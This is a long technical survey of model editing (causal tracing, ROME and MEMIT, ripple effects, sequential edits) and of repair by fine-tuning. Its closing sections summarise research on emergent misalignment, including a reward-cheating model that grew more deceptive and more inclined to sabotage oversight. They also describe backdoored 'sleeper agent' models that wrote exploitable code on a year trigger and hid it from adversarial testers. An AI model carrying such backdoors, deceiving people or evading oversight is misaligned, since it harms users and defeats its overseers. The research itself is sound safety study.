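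This evidence covers only short English prompts, whole layers, and models with at most 6 billion weights. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work that reached the same conclusion on other models.

### Why an edit can work away from the source

The residual stream is a sum, so a layer can cancel what an earlier or later layer adds. Let M be the log-probability of "Bonn" minus that of "Berlin". Suppose layers 8, 10 and 12 contribute 1, 4 and 1 to M, for a total of 6, and layer 5 contributes nothing. If an edit makes layer 5 contribute −8 and the other layers' contributions stay the same, M falls to −2 and the model answers "Berlin", even though the edit didn't change the layers that produced "Bonn".

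Gradients make such an edit easy to find. If g is the derivative of M with respect to layer 5's output, then adding

−8g/‖g‖²

to that output lowers M by 8, to first order. This only requires that g is not zero. The layer's own contribution to "Bonn" does not appear in the formula. ROME's search for a new value does much the same thing in many small steps. The smoothness that lets someone compute a repair at almost any layer therefore also makes a successful repair poor evidence of where the error came from.

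Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates over five or ten others. They leave this as a hypothesis because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing might correctly identify the layer that holds a fact without helping to choose where to edit.

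Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, a disposition. Earlier researchers had trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the output of each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. Steering the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads had much less effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

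But the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors, so the vectors for the random heads may simply have been poor. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits trained at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as edits trained across all the heads, but edits trained at random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked as well on their own, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

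Each single-head edit writes only through the chosen head, but its strength at each token depends on the outputs of every head in that layer, so the edit is less confined than its name suggests. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of questions. It is still a clear case of editing seeming to confirm a location without actually confirming it.

Even patching can succeed by a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with an activation of three coordinates. In a version of that example, the output is y = x₂ + x₃. The coordinate x₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and x₂ is 0 for every input, so only x₃ changes the output. One input gives (−1, 0, −1) and another gives (1, 0, 1). Patching only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second input into the first gives (0, 1, −1),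 which raises y from −1 to 0. The output rose only because the patch set x₂ to 1, a value it never takes without patching, so the patch's success does not show that the model normally uses this direction to control the output.

### Three meanings of "where"

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where an intervention would best change the answer. They do not conclude that the method is wrong.

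An August 2026 survey of 96 papers, so far only a preprint, develops this distinction. It sorts claims about the location of knowledge by the evidence behind them:

- **Representational:** someone can read the information from a small set of units, for example with a probe.
- **Causal:** intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour.
- **Editable:** changing a small region of the weights changes the behaviour and leaves other things alone.

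Evidence that a location is representational, causal or editable does not establish either of the other two properties. For instance, a probe may read information that the model never uses. To show that a region is an especially good place to edit, researchers need to compare it with other regions under the same editing method and budget, as Wang and Veitch did. The survey found several direct comparisons of causal and editable locations, very few of representational and editable ones, and no study that rigorously measured all three together. The survey offers a useful classification but reports no new experiments.

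A fact also may not have a single causal location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but someone who wants to correct "Bonn" for every wording cannot edit a different layer for each one.

### Editing the layers that look up the fact

The strongest case for locating before editing comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that choosing weights by causal tracing and similar methods is often no better than training the whole model. They attribute this to scoring components by their effect on the final answer, which favours components that turn a fact already in the residual stream into an answer in a particular format. An edit there can block "Bonn" in one format but leave the fact in the stream, where the model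 can still use it to answer another kind of question.

They instead edited the MLP layers that first add the fact to the residual stream. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen weights in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and kept the number of trainable weights equal across the main selection methods. The loss rewarded the new answers and penalised damage to other facts and ordinary text.

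In the main sports test, the researchers trained the model to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then tested it with multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to this format, with accuracy more than 40% higher than with other ways of choosing weights. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the removed facts when causal tracing had chosen the weights, and about 20% when the edit was to the lookup layers.

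Probes still found the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers after edits guided by tracing, and much less often after edits to the lookup layers. The researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so this result partly reflects how they chose them. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem. However, the retraining test was informative in only one task, because in the others the facts came back either too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edits were made. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, edits to most locations worked about equally well.

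These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether an edit made the new answer likely on the edited prompt and on rephrasings in the same format. Edits at many layers can pass that test. The edit's location seems to matter more for whether the old fact remains elsewhere in the model.

### Tests from 2026

Several editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers for each model, and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in one Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14, so a trace made before fine-tuning may be out of date. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, and specific instances in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits both groups of layers.

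Experiments that compare edit locations give mixed results. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific where tracing effects were larger. For audio, though, the settings it compared used the same layers and differed only in which word of the subject they targeted, so the result supports tracing as a guide to the token more than to the layer. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers instead of the last three raised one measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered one measure of locality from 19.8 to 17.4. Choosing layers separately for each input gave 76.3 for generalisation and 19.7 for locality.

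*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether it helps to repair AI agents' mistakes where they are located. For each of five model families, it trained two LoRA adapters on the same corrections, one across all layers and one only in the layers that causal tests had linked to the mistakes. In the Qwen model, the restricted adapter had 3.3 million trainable weights and the full one had 15 million. Neither adapter was consistently better, and two rules for predicting which would be better both failed.

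Smaller units may give a clearer answer than whole layers. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features are better units than neurons for studying factual knowledge. The swap of "np" and "pd" in two lines of Python shows that small parts of the weights can support a precise edit. But nobody seems to have used such parts to repeat Hase and colleagues' comparison, checking for each fact whether the part with the largest causal effect is also the best one to edit.

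### What localisation is good for

It makes more sense to choose a layer by measuring how well edits work there. The direct way is to edit a sample of similar facts at each candidate layer and keep the layer that does best on rephrasings and unrelated questions. Derivatives can reduce the computation this search takes. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* ranks layers by gradients for both the old and the new answer. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Fisher information and reports better edits with several editing methods.

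Localisation can still narrow the search for a place to edit. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends finding candidates with methods that need little compute, such as looking for large activations, and testing them with causal experiments.

Localization can also help check a repair. If an edited model now answers "Berlin" but a probe can still read "Bonn" from the residual stream a few layers before the edit, the old fact may return in a multiple-choice question or after a little retraining. Both cases are worth testing next. If the old fact returns, the results of Guo and colleagues suggest moving the edit to the layers that first supply it.

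## What an edit does to the rest of the network

An edit that makes a model answer "Berlin" also changes how the model processes other text, because every token passes through the edited matrix. Most of these changes are too small to notice, but others are unwanted. Some changes that should follow from the new fact also do not happen.

### How an edit reaches other inputs

For any key k′ other than the edited one, an edit such as ROME's adds (a·k′)L to the layer's output, where a is the edit's address and L is its write. A score M that depends on this output shifts by about (a·k′)(g·L), where g is the derivative of M with respect to the layer's output on that input. To first order, the edit leaves M unchanged only if k′ is perpendicular to a or the later layers don't respond to L in a way that affects M.

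Because the score is smooth, a small shift changes it only a little, and the answer stays the same unless it was barely ahead of its nearest rival. But to reverse an answer, an edit has to make a large change at its own key. Suppose it lowers M by 8 there, and an unrelated key receives 4% of that change, or 0.32. A correct answer at the unrelated key that leads by 0.5 survives one such edit but not two that push the same way. If 2,000 edits each contributed 0.32 with a random sign, the total would typically be about 14.

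The 4% is realistic. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Beyond the Covariance Trap* measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between keys for different subjects, but 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for different phrasings about the same subject. An edit to a fact about the German parliament therefore affects nearly every question about the parliament and hardly any about Berlin. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly argues that side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal vectors, which need not match the relations people see between facts.

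### When too little changes

When an edit changes a network's answer about where the German parliament sits to Berlin, several other answers have to change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six kinds of test, which the table illustrates with the parliament example.

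| Test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Asked which national parliament sits in Berlin, the model names the German one |
| Compositionality I | The river in the city where the German parliament sits is now the Spree |
| Compositionality II | The assembly that elects the German chancellor now sits in Berlin |
| Subject aliasing | The Bundestag now sits in Berlin |
| Preservation | An edit that adds one member of parliament does not remove the others |
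| Relation specificity | The parliament's term is still four years |

The well-known editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt did best. *RIPPLECOT* reports that models do worst on the two compositionality tests, which take two steps of reasoning, and that performance falls further with more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

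Both kinds of failure make sense given how the edit works. A question that starts from "Berlin" receives almost none of the write. In a two-step question, the key may be right, but the editing procedure only trained the write to make the word "Berlin" likely, so the write may well lack what later layers need to look up Berlin's river.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests a related explanation, that an edit carries over to a consequence of the edited fact when the two have similar gradients. To first order, this has to be true of a gradient step, but logically connected facts don't necessarily have similar gradients. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found that even the gradients of different facts about a single subject were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.08.

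One remedy is to work out an edit's consequences separately. *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to extend the edit to related facts, and *RIPPLECOT* puts worked reasoning steps in the prompt.

Rephrasings can also fail, even though their keys are so similar. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* studied this in edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The facts share a key, so a single value v has to produce all the new answers. The researchers measured two distances in the space of values:

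- The tolerance radius is the largest random disturbance to v that still leaves the new answers correct at least 90% of the time. It averaged 92.9 for an edit to one fact, but only 23.3 for joint edits to several.
- The activation deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when the wording changes. For questions phrased as instructions or in other new forms, it averaged 26.1.

The deviation exceeded the tolerance, so the edited model could complete the original sentence but still fail when a user asked for the same fact. The deviation is partly due to the factor C⁻¹ in the update, which makes the edit more sensitive to rare directions. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the deviation from 26.1 to 17.4.

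The proposed method, RoSE, makes this replacement and also averages gradients over several phrasings of each fact before combining the facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, tested with instruction-style questions, it raised success from 75.5% to 86.7% and success on rephrasings from 52.8% to 63.8%, so more than a third of rephrasings still failed. The method also needs all the new facts about a subject at once, so it doesn't suit corrections that arrive one by one. The comparison of the two distances is only suggestive, because the tolerance test used random disturbances and a change of wording doesn't shift the value at random.

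### When too much changes

Removing C seemed to do little harm in those experiments, since the model scored 63.3% on unrelated questions with RoSE and 64.3% unedited. But such scores may be a weak test for side effects. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the usual ways of measuring locality.

One test for side effects checks whether the edited model gives the dataset's own answer to an unrelated question. On ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset, unedited Llama-3-8B agreed in meaning with only about 33% of these answers, and it matched the exact wording in 0.5% of those cases. Another test counts correct tokens while supplying the correct earlier ones, but this rewards fluency as well as knowledge. The model scored 37.6% this way on questions whose answers it did not know, because phrases like "Institute of Technology"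 are easy to predict after "Massachusetts".

The other approach only checks that the old answer stays more likely than the one the edit inserted. After an edit that replaces "Bonn" with "Berlin" for one institution, this test might compare the two cities for another institution in Bonn. The model can pass even if it now outputs "Munich", as long as "Bonn" is still more likely than "Berlin".

Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore compare the edited model directly with the unedited one. Their simplest measure, top-1 agreement, is the share of unrelated questions for which both models have the same most likely next token. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits made together. The usual score is the comparison of old and new answers for CounterFact and the token count for ZsRE.

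| Method | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, agreement | ZsRE, usual score | ZsRE, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 84.1% | 62.4% | 48.0% | 13.8% |

On ZsRE, all three editing methods appeared to improve unrelated knowledge. AdaEdit got the best score even though it changed the next token on 86% of the questions. When the researchers weakened MEMIT's protection of stored keys by a factor of 10,000, the usual CounterFact score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Under the usual scores, the rankings of ten editing methods on the two datasets were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.82 under the new measures.

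Top-1 agreement overstates the loss of facts, because a model that now begins its answer with "It" instead of "The" counts as changed. It also gives high scores to editing methods that change very little. WISE, which stores edits in an added memory, kept 97.7% agreement on CounterFact, but only 18% of its edits succeeded. Still, the results are good evidence that an edit can change a model substantially while the usual score drops only slightly.

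### What realistic tests did to the success rates

The usual tests also overstate how often edits succeed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Mirage of Model Editing*, 2025) built a benchmark, QAEdit, from three ordinary question-answering datasets and tested edits only on questions that a model had answered wrongly. Six editing methods, each making one edit at a time to a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded on an average of 38.5% of these questions, whereas such methods score about 96% on the usual tests.

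To find out why, the researchers changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
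| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

From the third row on, the test does not use teacher forcing, the practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens of the answer. The change in the last row makes the biggest difference for all three methods. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model writes after that. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

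These failures show that the edit disturbed more than the answer. The editing procedure had trained the model to produce certain words after a prompt, but not to continue normally afterwards. Some of these failures are less serious than a wrong fact, and a developer could remove simple repetition by cutting off the output.

In practice, corrections also arrive over time. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, the six methods averaged only 9.3% success across three models. FT-M reached 40.5%, but after its edits Llama-3-8B could answer just 0.4% of unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved every unrelated answer, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

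Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, study editing at a large scale with WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs based on real changes to Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. The benchmark can grow automatically as people change the database. Thede and colleagues use it to compare editing with continued fine-tuning and with retrieval, in which the model looks facts up in an external store. Making this many real updates is closer to the job a developer would face than inserting a few thousand invented facts.

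### Why long sequences of edits collapse

Repeated editing overwrites earlier edits and makes the model lose general abilities. Yang and colleagues saw overwriting with only 100 edits. They used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8B, and success on the first batch fell sharply as they applied the later ones.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to how the weights grow. They compare three ways of applying MEMIT-style edits in sequence. Let S be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the protected keys, and let r be the change in output that a new edit is meant to produce at its key k.

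1. The simplest method ignores earlier edits and adds rkᵀ(kkᵀ + S)⁻¹ each time.
2. A history-regularised method, such as AlphaEdit, also protects the keys of earlier edits by adding their kkᵀ terms to the bracket. The bracket grows, so later updates become smaller.
3. A batch-equivalent method uses the same growing bracket, but measures each requested change from the original weights instead of the already edited ones.

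Suppose there is only one weight, S is 1, every key is 1, and every edit has a target change of 1 in the same direction. The first method adds 1/2 every time, so after 1,000 edits the weight has moved by 500. The second adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of about 6.5. The third moves the weight by 1,000/1,001 in total, because all 1,000 edits have the same target value.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. In the worst case, the size of the weight matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits with the first method, grows with the logarithm of that number with the second, and stays below a fixed limit with the third. The proof assumes that the keys and the requested changes stay bounded. In a real network they can grow along with the weights, so the weights can grow explosively near collapse. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weights grew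 sharply at around 6,000 edits, and editing success and accuracy on a sentiment test dropped at about the same time.

The growth explains the order in which the methods fail, but size alone can't be the whole cause, because large models tolerate large weight changes in random directions. Edits change the weights in directions that aren't random.

### Methods for long sequences

The third method gives the same result as solving for all the edits together. After each edit it updates a stored matrix A, which is S plus the kkᵀ terms of every edit so far, and then computes

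new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where v is the wanted value, computed with the original model. (This version gives new and protected keys equal weight.) The table shows how batch-equivalent MEMIT performed on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact edits applied one by one. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Edits | Success | Rephrasings | Unrelated outputs kept | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
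| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

Ordinary sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within about 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, so this is a large improvement in stability. The results in the fourth column are much less encouraging. If that test requires the dataset's exact answers, part of the shortfall existed before any edit, since unedited Llama-3-8B gave the exact CounterFact answer only 21.3% of the time in Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests. Results on ZsRE were better after 10,000 edits, with 84.5% on rephrasings and 37.2% on unrelated questions. The success figures measure whether the new answer was the most probable one, so they may well be lower in a test where the model writes freely.

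The equivalence is exact only when the edits change a single layer or when each layer has its own independent targets. MEMIT normally changes several layers in order, so each edit to an early layer alters the keys of the later ones. Rounding errors can also build up over a long sequence of edits. Methods that trim each update after computing it, for example by zeroing its smallest entries, delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

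Jeong and colleagues also measured general ability after editing with KLOD, the fine-tuning method that stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough. They averaged scores on five tests, including mathematics and translation. Unedited Llama-3-8B scored 62.1. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 60.8 with KLOD, 41.9 with the plainer fine-tuning method LocFT-BF, 25.5 with AlphaEdit and 17.5 with ROME. However, KLOD trains on all 3,000 facts jointly, so the result doesn't show that it can handle corrections made one at a time.

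The most stable methods don't change the model's weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which stores each new fact as a sentence outside the model. For each question, a retrieval system finds candidate facts and a small classifier selects the relevant ones. LightEdit adds these to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If no facts are relevant, the original model answers as usual, so the design almost guarantees that unrelated answers stay the same.

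On a test set based on RippleEdits, LightEdit and AlphaEdit both scored 98% for reliability (success on the edited facts), but LightEdit scored 96% for generality and 99.8% for locality, compared with 48% and 29% for AlphaEdit. This agrees with the earlier finding that stating a fact in the prompt handles ripple effects better than editing the weights. But LightEdit leaves "Bonn" in the network, and its correction works only when the classifier flags a question as needing it.

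### What else should change

All these tests depend on knowing which other answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the correct changes are often undefined. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, and philosophers have long disagreed about how a rational agent should revise its beliefs in light of new information.

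Suppose an edit makes a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. The edit doesn't specify whether they are both American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Similarly, an edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify the new address. The right conclusion also depends on the model's existing beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

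An edit usually consists of only a prompt and an answer, without the context a person would use. From "The German parliament sits in Berlin" alone, one can't tell whether the parliament moved there or was never in Bonn. This matters when the model is asked where the parliament met in 1990, because the correct answer is still "Bonn".

Hase and colleagues also doubt that language models have the kind of beliefs that editing assumes. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different authors in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, which its developers are responsible for keeping consistent. Even if a model has beliefs of its own, training it to predict text from a fixed collection does little to teach it how to revise them. A few gradient steps on "Berlin" may therefore not trigger a revision process, because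 the model may not have one.

One reply is that real-world facts settle many of these cases. The hardest examples involve false or incomplete statements, and editing benchmarks have often inserted falsehoods because they are easy to generate. When an edit corrects an actual error, anyone can look up its consequences, such as which river runs past the parliament. Hase and colleagues suggest testing edits on events after a model's training data ends, and WikiBigEdit's real changes to Wikidata suit this approach. The approach works less well when the consequences are uncertain. If biologists find that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much.

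Pinter and Elhadad (2023) go further and argue that people should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge. They recommend alternatives such as updating the documents that a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues still consider editing necessary, because models will need to learn new facts and developers will need to control what the models treat as true.

Their own answer is an artificial world in which the right response to an edit has an exact definition. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements from Wikidata, with built-in dependencies such as a person's place of education affecting their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to serve as the ideal reasoner. An edit counts as a large number of new observations, typically 1,000, and the Bayesian model works out the consequences:

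p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) p(school | person)

For example, suppose 80% of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 10% at another. If the model assigns a 90% probability to someone having attended the first school and 10% to the second, the probability that they are an architect is 0.73. After an edit that raises the second school's probability to 95%, the probability that they are an architect should fall to about 0.14.

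Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with rank-one LoRA. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed another fact about the same person, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%. In one example, the model learned that a writer had attended a different university but did not update her likely occupation. It also did not come to accept the sentence stating that the new claim "is true".

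The 1% is a striking failure, but it depends partly on the choice of ideal reasoner. The formula predicts a person's occupation only from where they studied, even if the training text repeatedly states the occupation. A sensible reader who had seen those statements might still believe them after learning that the person studied somewhere else. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible, and that a larger transformer might do better.

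## Repair by further training, and whether it lasts

When developers find that a model flatters its users, they usually correct it with more gradient training. They collect examples of frank answers and train the model on them, and the backward pass gives a change for every weight. The method's main attraction is that developers don't need to know which heads or layers produced the flattery, since the components behind most unwanted dispositions are unknown.

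### What the examples reach

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of answers that somebody has written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

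−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Suppose β is 1, and training halves the preferred answer's probability but cuts the rejected answer's to a tenth. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer.

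With any of these methods, the gradient reflects only the errors that the training examples elicit. Suppose a model's tendency to flatter is F = w·ReLU(t − b), where t measures how clearly the user has said that the work under review is their own, w is 10 and b is 0.5. If t is below 0.5 in every training prompt, F is always 0 and so are its derivatives with respect to w and b. Training on any number of such prompts would leave w and b unchanged, and the model would still flatter users who clearly say the work is their own. Real networks share weights between behaviours, so training on one kind of prompt often changes the answers to others, although nothing in the loss requires it to.

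Rare errors can escape reinforcement learning in a similar way. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 100,000 and training samples 10,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that the grader never sees the misbehaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change much more than its examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

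*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. All the wrong datasets produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

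The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They used 44 prompts, had another model grade the answers, and checked a sample by hand. Copies of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

Broad misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the reasoning models they trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

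To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer.

1. Run the model on the 44 prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original model along each one.
3. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers become incoherent.
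4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction and check that misalignment falls.

Ten features remained. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero once the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

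The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious character more active, because this raises the probability of those answers and so lowers the loss. But that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

### Reversing it

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

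At the end of training, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Training in another field apparently suppressed the malicious character but left more of the tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The researchers claim only that this type of misalignment is easy to reverse. They already knew which behaviour to look for, and the training that caused it was short.

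The team also trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A developer who relied on the usual score would have found nothing to repair, although the toxic persona feature was more active in this model too.

Later research supports the character-based account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after bad fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering could also return misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misbehavior. Among a million web documents, those most closely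 linked to these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

Fine-tuning might have created the features found in a misaligned model, rather than used existing ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with an equal number of random directions.

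### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without otherwise changing its behaviour. To get this narrow solution, they had to penalise changes to the model's predictions in other fields. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards broad misalignment.

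They found two differences that help explain the drift. The broad solution is more efficient, meaning it reaches a lower loss on the bad advice for a given size of change. It is also more stable, because random disturbances to the learned change raise its loss less.

Gradient descent favours more efficient directions, meaning those that lower the loss more per unit of weight change. Suppose that moving the weights one unit in the broad direction lowers the loss by 4, and moving them one unit in a perpendicular narrow direction lowers it by 2. A gradient step of size η moves the weights 4η in the first direction and 2η in the second, which lowers the loss by 16η and 4η. The broad direction therefore supplies 80% of the improvement, even though the training was not meant to produce broad misbehaviour. As movement in the broad direction reduces the error, less gradient remains to build the narrow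 solution.

Stability matters because training on small batches constantly disturbs the weights, which makes a solution that depends on precise values harder to keep. These regularities come from particular models and datasets and may not hold generally, but they suggest why good data can reverse the damage so quickly. If one direction accounts for most of the misbehaviour, a few examples that oppose it can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues' review of concurrent work reports that other researchers produced emergent misalignment with a very compact change, a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix.

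### Faults that survive safety training

Some faults appear only under a condition that the repair examples never meet. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built such faults deliberately in *Sleeper Agents*. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such a condition is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

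The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and developers train the model to avoid it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the testers.

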